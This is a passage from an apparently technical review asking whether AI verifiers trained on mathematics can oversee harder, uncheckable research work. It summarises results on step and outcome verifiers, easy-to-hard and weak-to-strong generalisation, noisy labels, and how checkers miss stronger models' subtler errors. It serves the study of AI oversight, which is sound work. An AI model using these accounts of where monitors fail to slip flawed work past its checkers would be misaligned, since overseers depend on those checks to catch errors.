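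Testing premise 2 therefore requires comparing the verifier with an untrained model. A developer deciding whether to use the verifier also needs a comparison with voting, which FoVer's results do not include. The comparison with an untrained model is imperfect for the verifier that scored 62.0, because that verifier started from a version of Qwen specialized in mathematics, while the baseline was the general version.

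### Formal training and strictness

FoVer training improved verifiers' ability to find errors in ordinary mathematics far more than their ability to choose correct answers. On ProcessBench, the chance that the verifier scored a correct step above a wrong one rose from 67% to 77% for Llama and from 76% to 86% for Qwen. When the verifiers chose among answers to mathematics problems, accuracy rose by less than two percentage points on average.

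In one example, formal training helped a Llama verifier detect a reasoning error. The puzzle asked when Sarah could have visited an art show, and the proposed answer was 11am to 2pm, although a witness had seen her at the office then. Llama gave that step a score of 0.94 before FoVer training and 0.06 after it.

The second example asks for the whole number x for which x/7 lies between 3/5 and 7/9. A solution correctly reduced this to 4.2 < x < 5.44, rounding 5.444… to two decimal places. The untrained model scored the step 1.00, but the FoVer version scored it 0.68. The rounding doesn't affect the answer, which is 5 either way. Kamoi and colleagues warn that formal labels may make verifiers too strict about steps that are acceptable but imprecise. In policy work, where most estimates are rounded, such a verifier would mark many acceptable steps as errors.

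### Finding errors outside mathematics

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, tested how well verifiers find errors in 3,595 solutions that 15 models wrote to science and logic problems. Three human annotators looked for the first wrong step in each solution, and the team kept only solutions on which at least two annotators agreed.

The verifiers' F1 score is the harmonic mean of their accuracy on flawed solutions, where they must locate the first error, and their accuracy on correct solutions, where they must find none. The score is low if either accuracy is low, so a verifier that accepts every solution scores zero, even though it is right about all the correct ones.

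The best of the 13 step verifiers, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 78.3 on the mathematics problems in ProcessBench but averaged 37.4 across the nine areas of science and logic. The verifier trained on PRM800K fell from 56.5 to 18.7, and FoVer's Qwen verifier fell from 51.5 to 23.5. VersaPRM's score dropped less, from 51.5 to 34.1.

General models that were simply prompted to find the first error did much better than the step verifiers outside mathematics. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 79.8 in mathematics, close to the best step verifier, and 55.4 in the other areas, 18 points higher than that verifier. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 63.8 in those areas, and GPT-5.5 averaged 50.1, or 58.9 when it reasoned at length first. The step verifiers were not trained from these models, some of which are far larger, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of mathematical training. But general models are the obvious alternative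 for anyone who needs a checker today.

The step verifiers mostly failed by missing errors. On average, the four best, which included VersaPRM, found the first error in about 25% of flawed solutions, missed it in 53%, and wrongly flagged an earlier step in 23%. They did worst on errors of knowledge, missing 67%, but they also missed half of the errors in logic.

Even these scores may be optimistic for the five verifiers, including VersaPRM, that output a number without a fixed pass mark. For each area, Sun and colleagues set the pass mark that worked best on 40 solutions with known labels, which a developer could not do without an answer key.

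### Models trained by reinforcement learning as judges

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model to solve problems in one subject, then use it as a judge in another. Dario Amodei's remarks about generalization concern this kind of training. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), researchers further trained copies of one 4-billion-parameter model, each in a single area: mathematics, code, science, following instructions, or using software tools as an agent. Each model then judged its own answers twice, once from the final answer alone and once from the reasoning alone. The researchers checked both kinds of judgement against the answer key.

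Training in mathematics raised the model's accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 42.7% to 58.5%. Its score for judging final answers on GPQA also rose, from 48.3 to 60.9, but its score for judging the reasoning fell from 73.4 to 56.2. Training in code had a similar but smaller effect, lowering the reasoning score to 67.5. Across all the trained models, problem-solving ability correlated positively with judgement of final answers (0.63) and negatively with judgement of reasoning (−0.53).

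This suggests that a model can get better at solving problems without getting better at checking answers, so evidence that a model solves new kinds of problems is not enough for premise 2. But each model judged its own answers, so the models faced different tests. After training in mathematics, the model answered more science questions correctly. A judge that rejected every answer would have been right 57% of the time on the original model's answers, but only 42% of the time on the mathematics-trained model's. Some of the fall in judging accuracy may therefore be due to the change in the answers rather than to worse judging.

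The agent-trained model allows a fairer comparison, because its accuracy on GPQA, 46.1%, was close to the original model's. It scored 81.1 for judging scientific reasoning, the highest of any model, while the model trained on science scored 78.5. It also scored highest for judging reasoning in mathematics, code and instruction-following. The researchers attribute this to an agent's need to keep checking what its tools return before it takes the next action. If they are right, practice at checking may matter more than the subject a model is trained on.

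### Does transfer follow deductive form?

Another possible explanation is that a verifier trained on mathematics learns to check deductions, so its skill transfers to any work in which each step must follow strictly from earlier ones. This would explain the good results in code and physics and the poor ones in law and philosophy. It also fits some of FoVer's results. Training on logic alone raised Llama's score on HANS from 69.2 to 75.2, and training on proofs of word problems alone raised it to 76.8, so two subjects with the same deductive form helped about equally.

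Sun and colleagues' results at first seem to refute this idea, because the best mathematics verifier scored only 36.7 on deductive logic, slightly below its own average. However, the deductive solutions were the longest in the benchmark, at 21 steps on average, and every model found them hard. A rough way to allow for difficulty is to divide the verifier's score in each area by Gemini 3.8 Flash's:

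| Area | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (ProcessBench) | 78.3 | 83.4 | 94% |
| Analogy | 49.4 | 55.2 | 89% |
| Deduction | 36.7 | 48.3 | 76% |
| Chemistry | 40.8 | 55.3 | 74% |
| Physics | 48.7 | 67.6 | 72% |
| Computer science | 46.2 | 69.4 | 67% |
| Biology | 33.6 | 61.6 | 55% |
| Mixed logic | 36.7 | 69.0 | 53% |
| Induction (finding a rule from examples) | 35.8 | 76.0 | 47% |
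| Abduction (finding the likeliest cause) | 8.5 | 71.3 | 12% |

By this measure, verifiers do better in deduction and the more mathematical sciences than in biology, induction and abduction. Analogy is an exception, because recognizing that two stories are alike isn't deduction.

Other results are harder to reconcile with the idea that deductive form explains the gains. Sun and colleagues took their deductive problems from FOLIO, a set of formal logic problems in ordinary English. FoVer training barely affected the choice of answers on these problems. Llama's score rose from 58.6 to 60.1, and Qwen's fell from 64.0 to 63.5. If the idea were right, the gains should have been largest here, because FOLIO is about as close as everyday language gets to FoVer's training data.

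Verifiers trained on mathematics also did poorly on planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or moving between rooms, even though strict rules determine whether each action is possible. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) used a planning program to label nearly a million steps by whether the action was allowed and how well it served the goal. The verifier trained on PRM800K scored an F1 of 1.6 on these puzzles because it passed almost everything. A stronger mathematics verifier scored 44.0 on the puzzles and 17.3 on the type about rooms. After further training on only the other types, it scored 90.3 on the room puzzles.

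Pisano and Navigli also tested whether planning data helps in ordinary subjects. They trained Llama on PRM800K with and without it, then measured how well each version found errors. Adding the planning data raised F1 from 25.0 to 36.6 in biology and from 24.0 to 35.5 in medicine, but only from 22.4 to 28.1 in logic. If the gains came from a shared deductive form, logic should have improved more than biology and medicine. The version with planning data was also trained on far more examples, and the team did not test adding the same amount of mathematics data instead, so quantity may explain part of the improvement.

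Pisano and Navigli offer a narrower explanation than deductive form. A verifier that judges plans must check whether the conditions for each action are met, and this may help it check whether the assumptions behind a reasoning step hold. When they read 100 examples, they found that verifiers trained with planning data more reliably caught invalid assumptions and unjustified constraints, not just execution errors. The agent-trained model had similar practice, since it also had to track how a situation changed after each action. Two experiments with different designs can't establish that this is the skill that transfers, but they suggest that mathematics may not be the best subject for teaching it.

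## Why verifiers lose accuracy outside their training subject

Training on mathematics may give a verifier some general skill at checking. Premise 3 is that this skill, together with what the underlying model already knows, is enough to judge the target work. It may not be enough if the verifier lacks the relevant facts. Developers may also have no good labels for retraining the verifier, and step verifiers have particular trouble with long solutions.

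### Missing knowledge

A step in a solution can follow from the earlier steps and still be false. Lee and colleagues give an example from law, in which a shopper sees that a display case is about to fall on a stranger, and the question is whether the shopper has a duty to act. The solution rejects one option on the grounds that the "Good Samaritan" law protects people from liability for failing to help. The option would be wrong if the law did that, but such laws typically protect people who do help. A verifier would not learn this from training on algebra.

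A model can also fail to apply a fact that it states correctly. The model that checked this solution stated the law correctly, yet approved the step without mentioning that the solution had misstated it. Lee and colleagues then used the check to train a verifier, because the check's overall verdict matched the answer key.

Step verifiers missed errors of knowledge more often than any other kind in Sun and colleagues' benchmark. Zeng and colleagues gave two mathematics verifiers the same training in 14 subjects, and the one built on a model specialized in mathematics ended up worse than the one built on a general model. They attribute this to the specialized model's weaker general knowledge, although the two models also differ in other ways.

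Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, examined when a checker needs to know more than the generator. They had one model answer a question and a second model read the answer, then measured the probability the second model assigned to each token (a word or part of a word). The surprise score is the inverse of the geometric mean of these probabilities, and a high score suggests a mistake. For example, if the two tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, their geometric mean is 0.1 and the score is 10.

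The experiments used pairs drawn from seven small models. The signal's score was the chance that the second model assigned a lower probability to a wrong answer from the first model than to a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the average was 0.73, against 0.59 for a signal based on the first model's own uncertainty. The score barely depended on how much more accurate the second model was (a correlation of 0.12). A second model of the same size but from another family could work, apparently because the two made different mistakes.

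On TriviaQA, where models write their own answers, the signal did tend to work better when the second model had a larger advantage in accuracy (a correlation of 0.63). It averaged 0.78 for pairs with a large gap in accuracy and 0.59 for pairs with a small gap. For one pair with almost equal accuracy, it fell to 0.42, slightly worse than guessing. Gorbett and Jana explain that two similar models may lack the same facts, in which case neither assigns a low probability to the other's error.

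Research and policy work resembles the open-ended questions more than the multiple-choice ones, so this is evidence against premise 3. It is indirect evidence, because surprise is not the same as a trained verifier's judgement. Gorbett and Jana also did not test a checker that was less accurate than the generator, which is what developers would have when overseeing their strongest models.

One of their comparisons is more encouraging. When they asked the second model whether the answer was right, its replies were close to guessing on MMLU (0.52), but its surprise scored 0.75 on the same pairs. The model evidently had relevant knowledge that it didn't use in its verdicts. Training it as a verifier might help it use that knowledge, but could not supply facts it never learned.

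Subjects also differ in what makes a step good. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, argues that a generic correctness score cannot distinguish a lucky prediction from a sound one, and that developers need to build in expertise, such as a comparison with clinical guidelines. Even two deductive subjects can call for different signals. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tested many ways of rewarding individual steps and found none that worked. Where a plausible signal existed, it differed substantially between linear algebra and logic. But those rewards came from rules, heuristics and a prompted model's judgements, and a trained verifier might have done better.

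### Missing labels

The obvious fix is to train the verifier on the subjects where it does badly. Zeng and colleagues trained VersaPRM this way, and it beat the mathematics verifiers in every subject they tested. A larger model, which was given the correct answers, produced the training labels. It checked 84,098 solutions to 5,750 exam questions and found no error in 36,935.

The labelling model depended heavily on being given the correct answer and definitions of good and bad steps. When Zeng and colleagues withheld both, its agreement with their own judgement fell from 83% to 7% on the solutions first labelled "all correct", but only from 70% to 62% on those labelled "contains an error". The model had apparently begun to reject sound work, since they considered about 25 of the 30 "all correct" solutions sound and it must have rejected at least 23 of those.

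With only 30 solutions, the original rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 93%. Losing the definitions may also have caused some of the drop, because they included an instruction to accept steps that were correct but unnecessary. Without that instruction, the model might have marked harmless repetition as an error even with the answer available. Removing the answer and the definitions one at a time would have separated their effects.

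For uncheckable work, developers have no correct answer to give the labelling model. They could give it an expert's best guess, but the guess might be wrong. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested how models grade when the reference answer is wrong. They told 13 models to grade strictly against the reference, then replaced the true reference with a false one. On science questions with a randomly chosen replacement, Llama-3.3-70B's grading accuracy fell from 96.0% to 36.2%, because it often relied on what it had learned in training instead of the reference. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

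Neither behaviour would make the repair work. A model like Llama may ignore the expert when they disagree, which is when the expert's view would be most useful. A model like GPT-5 is more likely to follow the expert, and would then pass the expert's mistakes on to the verifier.

Sampling continuations would not solve the problem, because it also needs an answer key. Even in mathematics, where answer keys exist, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond the First Error* that labels sampled from two different models matched on only 79% of steps, and less often on longer solutions. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* proposes lowering the labels of steps that the solution later corrects, to reduce one source of error.

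When Lee and colleagues flipped some of PRM800K's human labels, discriminative step verifiers became much less accurate, while generative ones lost little accuracy. Developers moving into a new subject should therefore expect poor labels to reduce accuracy most in discriminative step verifiers.

### Four kinds of verifier compared

Lee and colleagues trained discriminative and generative versions of both the outcome verifier and the step verifier, all from the same 14-billion-parameter model. They used Zeng and colleagues' questions and labels from 14 subjects. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly when each verifier picked the best of 16 solutions, averaged over the subjects:

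| Generator | Majority voting | Discriminative outcome | Discriminative step | Generative outcome | Generative step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |

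The generative outcome verifier performed best with every generator. The two discriminative verifiers were nearly tied, so step labels gave no clear benefit. In mathematics, however, the team reproduced the usual result that a discriminative step verifier beats a discriminative outcome verifier.

The quality of the labels changed along with the subject, so the results do not show that step-level checking works only in mathematics. In the mathematics experiment, both kinds of verifier learned from human step labels, and a solution counted as correct only if every step was correct. In the 14-subject experiment, the step verifiers learned from the labels that Zeng and colleagues estimate to be right for about 75% of solutions, while the outcome labels came from the answer key. The step verifiers might have kept their lead if experts had labelled the law and medicine solutions.

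Lee and colleagues trained generative verifiers only on written checks that agreed with the existing labels, which put the step verifier at a further disadvantage. A check for the outcome verifier had to match one label, but a check for the step verifier had to match every label up to the first error, which is harder in a long solution. About 51% of the outcome checks and 28% of the step checks matched. In engineering, where solutions tend to be long, only 13.5% of the step checks did. The step verifier therefore trained mostly on shorter solutions than it later had to judge.

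This doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. A looser filter raised the survival rate to 45.5% and reduced the length mismatch by about a third, but improved the generative step verifier's accuracy by only half a percentage point.

### Errors that add up over long arguments

A step verifier has more chances to make a mistake in a longer argument. Suppose it wrongly flags 3% of sound steps, its mistakes are independent, and one flag is enough to reject an argument. A sound 5-step argument then passes 86% of the time (0.97⁵), while a sound 30-step argument passes 40% of the time (0.97³⁰). To pass 86% of sound 30-step arguments, the verifier could wrongly flag only about 0.5% of sound steps.

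False alarms mainly make rejections less informative. Suppose the same verifier catches 60% of real errors, and half of the arguments it reads are sound while the rest contain a single error. About 71% of the arguments it passes are sound, whether they have 5 steps or 30. But 18% of the 5-step arguments it rejects are sound, compared with 42% of the 30-step ones. A reviewer who kept finding nothing wrong with rejected work would probably start to ignore the verifier.

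A verifier's mistakes are correlated. One that wrongly flags a certain notation may do so throughout one argument and never in another, so more sound arguments would pass than the calculation implies. Developers can also set a lower pass mark for long arguments, but the verifier will then miss more errors.

Lee and colleagues prove a related result for verifiers that multiply their step scores. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the error in the logarithm of the overall score is the sum of the errors at each step. They assume that these errors have an average variance of at least σ², that errors more than k steps apart are unrelated, and that nearby errors cancel only to a limited degree, ρ. For a solution with T steps, the expected squared error is then at least

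(σ² − 2kρ)T.

If σ² is 0.05 and errors never cancel, the total is 0.25 for 5 steps and 1.5 for 30. That would put the score off by a factor of about 1.6 for the short solution and 3.4 for the long one. Generative step verifiers do worse because sampling a written check adds variance at every step.

The team derives a limit on outcome verifiers' error that does not depend on length, but only by assuming that the variance of that error does not grow with length. That assumption may be false, since a 30-step argument is also harder to judge as a whole than a short one. The theorems show how errors in step scores build up, but not that a single verdict avoids the problem.

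The experimental evidence that longer solutions hurt step verifiers is mixed. As solutions grew from one or two steps to 14 or more, both step verifiers lost accuracy relative to the outcome verifiers. Lee and colleagues also measured the correlation across subjects between average solution length and each verifier's gain over majority voting. It was −0.61 for the generative step verifier, but only −0.06 for the discriminative one, and it was positive for the outcome verifiers.

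### Mistakes that a solution later corrects

Models that reason at length often make a mistake and then correct it. A model might write that 7 × 8 is 54, correct this to 56 two lines later, and finish with the right answer. Developers usually discard everything after the first wrong step, so most step verifiers are trained without labelled examples of recovery, as if a solution could never recover from an error. If a verifier then judges a solution by its lowest step score, the corrected mistake still counts against the whole solution.

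Yang and colleagues measured how often three mathematics verifiers accepted solutions that ended in the right answer, with and without a corrected error. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 98% of the solutions without errors and 88% of those with a corrected error. The rates were 93% and 59% for Skywork's verifier, and 79% and 27% for Math-Shepherd's.

Developers can reduce the problem by changing how they label the steps in training solutions. Under one set of rules, a step that builds on an earlier mistake is labeled wrong, but one that corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach is labeled right. A verifier trained on such labels scored 81.6% when choosing among 64 solutions to each problem in a standard mathematics test, compared with 77.8% for the best existing verifier. A strong reasoning model supplied the labels, so the rules would be much harder to apply in subjects where no model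 can reliably recognize a successful correction.

Lee and colleagues found that 15.3% of the solutions in ProcessBench had a right answer despite at least one wrong step. Outcome verifiers did much better on these solutions than step verifiers, and a 7-billion-parameter step verifier did worse than a 1.5-billion-parameter one. But this group can include both solutions that correct their mistakes and solutions that are right by luck, such as when two errors cancel. The test counts rejecting a lucky solution as a mistake, although an overseer of research would want it rejected because the reasoning is bad.

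Outcome verifiers use the reasoning in a solution and don't just recognize right answers. When Lee and colleagues replaced all but the last step of each solution with steps from other solutions, the verifiers' scores dropped significantly. But the verifiers may be checking only whether the reasoning fits the question, since steps taken from other solutions would often be obviously out of place.

Step verifiers may not be much better at judging reasoning separately from the final answer. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) compares several kinds of reward with independent annotations of each step. The rewards, including the scores of two step verifiers, depended mostly on whether the final answer was right and too little on whether the reasoning was valid.

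### Learning a new subject from few examples

Generative verifiers needed little training, which gives premise 3 some support. Lee and colleagues trained separate verifiers on each of the 14 subjects and compared them with verifiers trained on all 14. The generative verifiers trained on one subject were only slightly less accurate, and a few were more accurate, even though some subjects had very little data (history had just 81 training questions). A laboratory might therefore be able to adapt a generative verifier to a new subject with a small set of carefully labelled examples.

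Each single-subject verifier was tested on the subject it had trained on, so this experiment did not test transfer. The discriminative verifiers provide better evidence of transfer, because they did much worse when trained on one subject than when trained on all of them. Examples from other subjects must therefore have taught them something useful. Part of that may have been the question format, which was the same throughout.

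To control for format and quantity, Zeng and colleagues trained one verifier on the mathematics portion of their data and another on a random sample of the same size from all subjects. The verifier trained on the mixed sample did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it. Developers who want a verifier that works on unfamiliar subjects should probably train it on many subjects that have answer keys instead of on mathematics alone.

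Lee and colleagues also tested their multi-subject verifiers on new exams. The generative verifiers clearly beat the discriminative ones on medical and legal questions, and the generative outcome verifier did best on graduate-level science. But law and health were both among the training subjects, and all of the exams had answer keys.

### What this means for step-level oversight

Checking every step appeals to people who want to oversee research because it seems to let them judge work whose outcome nobody can confirm. The survey of reward modelling makes this case for medicine, finance and science. It calls step supervision "often the primary signal" where outcomes are slow or expensive to check, and notes that a right answer reached by flawed reasoning can harm a patient.

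Lee and colleagues' results don't refute that argument, since they scored every verifier by whether it picked correct final answers. The results do weaken the assumption that finer-grained checking is automatically more reliable. But their most accurate verifier was trained on final-answer labels, which uncheckable work lacks. An outcome verifier trained on exams could still produce a verdict on a policy memo, but nobody has shown that the verdict would be reliable.

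Some of the step verifier's weaknesses come from design choices that developers can change. A verifier could read an argument to the end before judging any step, and its labels could allow for corrections. It could also write out its reasons, so that a person can see which step it objects to and why. Writing out reasons takes more computing power. Lee and colleagues' generative outcome verifier needed over 100 times as long per solution as the discriminative ones.

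Developers could also have a second, independent checker confirm each flag before rejecting an argument. If it had the same 3% false-alarm rate, a sound 30-step argument would pass 97% of the time instead of 40%. But if each checker catches 60% of real errors, requiring both to agree would catch only 36%. These figures also assume that the checkers make errors independently, which they would not do if they lacked the same facts.

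## What easy-to-hard and weak-to-strong experiments show

Premise 4 requires a checker to stay accurate when the work gets harder and when the generator gets stronger. In easy-to-hard experiments, researchers train a model on problems that people can mark reliably and test it on harder ones. In weak-to-strong experiments, they train a strong model on a weaker model's labels and test whether it outperforms the weaker model. Both simulate supervising AI whose work people cannot judge, but the researchers always have an answer key to measure the results against.

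### Verifiers trained on easy problems

The competition problems in the MATH dataset come in five levels of difficulty. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun, Yu and colleagues trained generators and verifiers on solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3, then used them on levels 4 and 5, for which they supplied only the questions. They built the generators and verifiers from the 7-billion and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, a mathematics model.

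The verifiers remained useful on hard problems, where weighted voting beat majority voting by more than it did on easy ones. With 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34-billion-parameter models got 52.5% of a 500-problem test right. Majority voting over 256 solutions got at most 46.0%, although the larger number of solutions may explain part of the difference. The 7-billion-parameter verifier also improved the choice among the larger generator's solutions, which is modest evidence that a verifier can evaluate a stronger generator's work.

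The pattern held for programming. The team trained an outcome verifier on introductory problems only and had it pick the best of 16 programs. The larger generator then solved 10.7% of interview-level problems, up from 3.3%, and 3 out of 100 competition problems, up from none.

Sun, Yu and colleagues start from the idea that evaluating work is easier than producing it. To factor x⁴ + 4, a solver has to think of adding and subtracting 4x², which gives (x² + 2x + 2)(x² − 2x + 2). A checker only has to multiply the brackets, which is school algebra. Judging one line at a time also helps, because a hard solution often consists of many lines that are easy to check. But the checker loses this advantage if a line relies on a theorem the checker hasn't learned, or if the solution omits a case and no single line is wrong.

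The verifier contributed less as a training reward. The smaller generator initially solved 28.2% of the easy test problems and 12.2% of the hard ones. Reinforcement learning on easy problems, with a reward for right answers, raised these figures to 42.0% and 14.1%. Adding hard problems to the training, with the verifier supplying their only reward, raised the figures to 45.4% and 14.9%. The test had about 260 hard problems, so the increase from 14.1% to 14.9% means two more problems solved. In a run with different training data and another training method, adding hard problems lowered accuracy on the hard test problems from 16.0% to 10.7%.

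The team emphasizes that its best small model, trained with human supervision on easy problems only, scored 34.0%, compared with 33.0% for an earlier model trained on all levels. This is weak evidence that easy supervision is as good as full supervision, because the lead is five problems and the earlier model, from *Math-Shepherd*, used a different base model.

### How far easy training data goes

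Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested models that answer questions rather than check answers. They compared three versions of a model on hard questions: one that had seen easy examples, one that had seen hard examples, and one that had seen none. Their measure is the supervision gap recovered:

(easy − none) / (hard − none)

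For example, if a model scores 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, easy examples recover 80% of the gap.

Hase and colleagues used four sets of questions and seven ways of defining difficulty, such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. Easy examples usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. For a 70-billion-parameter model, ten examples in the prompt were often enough. Ten school questions cannot teach a model college physics, so the researchers conclude that the examples draw out knowledge the model already has.

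Easy data can be better for training even where hard data exists, because its labels can be more accurate. In one experiment, a model trained on easy questions with 10% of the labels wrong did better on hard questions than a model trained on hard questions with 20% wrong. This supports part of the transfer plan's reasoning, since labels for mathematics are more accurate than labels for policy work.

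The benefit shrank as the examples became easier relative to the test questions. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the performance gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%. The team warns that its results may not extend to unsolved scientific questions, because it could only test on questions with reliable answers.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker generalization. Instead of using human ratings, they estimated difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models. In their formula, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

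1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

A model of ability 1 has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1, and a 12% chance for one of difficulty 3. The researchers sorted each of six datasets into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained a model on one group at a time, and tested it on the other nine.

Training helped most on questions similar in difficulty to the training questions. After training on the easiest questions in MMLU-Pro, a 14-billion-parameter model improved on slightly harder ones, but the benefit shrank quickly in the harder half. When the gap in difficulty was large, models sometimes did worse than before training. Kordi and colleagues argue that earlier studies overestimated generalization partly because people misjudge what is hard for models. For example, the number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for models in GSM8K (0.49) but not in MATH (−0.08).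 A developer who relies on human difficulty ratings could therefore unknowingly use a checker on work that is much harder for it than anything in its tests.

But this study also tested solvers rather than checkers. Its training groups were small, with about 130 problems each for MATH, and the models learned by imitating example answers. Sun, Yu and colleagues had suggested that imitation transfers poorly to hard problems and that verifiers might do better.

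The training method seems to matter. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that when models trained on small graph problems, every method except plain imitation improved performance on larger ones, and reinforcement learning worked best. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) covers training in which a teacher model comments on every token of a student model's own attempts. Training on grade-school problems and training on very hard ones led to final scores within two points of each other, although a mixture of difficulties usually worked better than either. The teacher's comments convey far more information than a right-or-wrong label, so this result is weak evidence about learning from labels alone.

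In the graph experiments, models had more trouble when the same kind of problem was represented differently than when it was made larger. This is a concern for the transfer plan, because moving from algebra to policy analysis changes far more than the representation.

### Checkers facing harder problems and stronger generators

*Variation in Verification* (2025) directly measures the two changes in premise 4 and finds that they cause different mistakes. On harder problems, verifiers recognized fewer of the correct answers, but difficulty did not predict how well they rejected wrong ones. Verifiers had more trouble detecting errors made by stronger generators.

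The difficulty of detecting a strong generator's errors matters more for oversight. In the earlier example, the generator gets 80 of 100 answers right, and the checker passes 72 right answers and 2 wrong ones. Suppose a stronger generator gets 90 right, but its errors are subtler and the checker passes half of them. If the checker still passes 90% of the right answers, it passes 81 right answers and 5 wrong ones. It therefore passes more than twice as many wrong answers as before, even though the generator makes half as many mistakes.

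Results from *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of step checking on frontier mathematics, are more encouraging about overseeing difficult work. Three models checked their own solutions, and human annotators judged both the steps and the checks. All three models were correct more often when checking steps than when writing them. The paper suggests that verifiers may therefore not need to be as powerful as the generators they check.

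However, a model can reach the lower figure without checking anything. If 70 of its 100 steps are right and it approves all 100, 70% of its verdicts are right. If it catches 10 of the 30 errors and wrongly rejects 2 sound steps, the figure rises to 78%, but it still misses 20 errors. The comparison shows that the models rejected more wrong steps than sound ones, which is a weak standard for an overseer.

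Training labels are also harder to get for hard problems. When developers label a step by sampling continuations from it and counting the correct ones, they may find none. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, drew more samples on hard problems until more than ten reached the right answer. This works only on problems the sampling model can sometimes solve, which is one reason developers would like a verifier trained on easy problems to be enough for hard ones.

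### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) studied a different problem, in which the supervisor is unreliable on the task that matters. They trained a small model on correct labels and used it to label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistaken ones. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels and used its performance as the ceiling.

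The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from the weak supervisor to the ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 70%, the PGR is 10/20, or 50%. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0%.

The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, whose training computation spanned seven orders of magnitude, on three families of tasks:

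| Task family | What the model predicts | PGR with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | One of two answers about ethics, inference, sentiment and so on | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confident predictions |
| Chess puzzles | The best first move | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Training through models of intermediate size |
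| ChatGPT reward modelling | Which of several replies a person prefers | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on unlabelled conversations |

On the language benchmarks, rewarding confident predictions raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student. Reward modelling is more relevant here because a reward model is a kind of checker, but the extra training raised its PGR by only 10 to 20 points. Burns and colleagues suggest that language models may not naturally represent the task of comparing replies. They did not train generators against these reward models.

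PGR can also overstate the supervisor's contribution. Hase and colleagues point out that a strong model with no training on the task may already do much better than a trained weak one. Suppose the strong model in the example above would have scored 68% without any training on the task. The PGR would still be 50%, but the weak labels would have raised the model's score by only two points.

Burns and colleagues attribute their positive results to elicitation. They argue that a model that can write complicated code should already be able to judge whether the code follows the user's instructions. Weak labels then only need to indicate which part of the model's existing knowledge it should report, without teaching it the task.

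One experiment fits this explanation well. It used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, trained on correct labels. The probe was 72% accurate on the original model and 78% accurate after the model had trained on weak labels, compared with 82% for a model trained fully on correct labels. Training on the flawed labels had made the truth easier to read from the model's activations. In another experiment, an old image classifier supervised a model that had learned from images without labels, so the student could not have picked up the answers from text on the internet. The student recovered 40% to 60% of the gap.

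The students also copied their supervisors' mistakes, agreeing with them more often than the supervisors were right. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 15 points on the language benchmarks, but finding the peak required the correct labels. Using the weak labels to choose when to stop gained only about 5 points.

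Theoretical results for simpler models are similar. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows that with plenty of data, a student can correct its supervisor's labels early in training and then get worse if training continues. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that earlier explanations assumed conditions such as early stopping, or a student with greater capacity or stronger constraints on what it learns. It shows that in simple models, gains can arise without these conditions.

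### Weak critics in place of weak labellers

A weak supervisor may be able to point out a problem without knowing the right answer. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answered a question, a weak model criticized the answer, and the strong model revised it. A criticism as general as "check a boundary case" could be useful.

| Test | Strong model's first answer | After criticism and revision |
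|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.5 | 52.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.6 | 72.1 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (mathematics) | 71.7 | 75.0 |

On the 60 AIME problems, the gain amounts to two problems. The critic scored only 40.0% on these problems by itself, so it helped, or at least did not hinder, a much better model.

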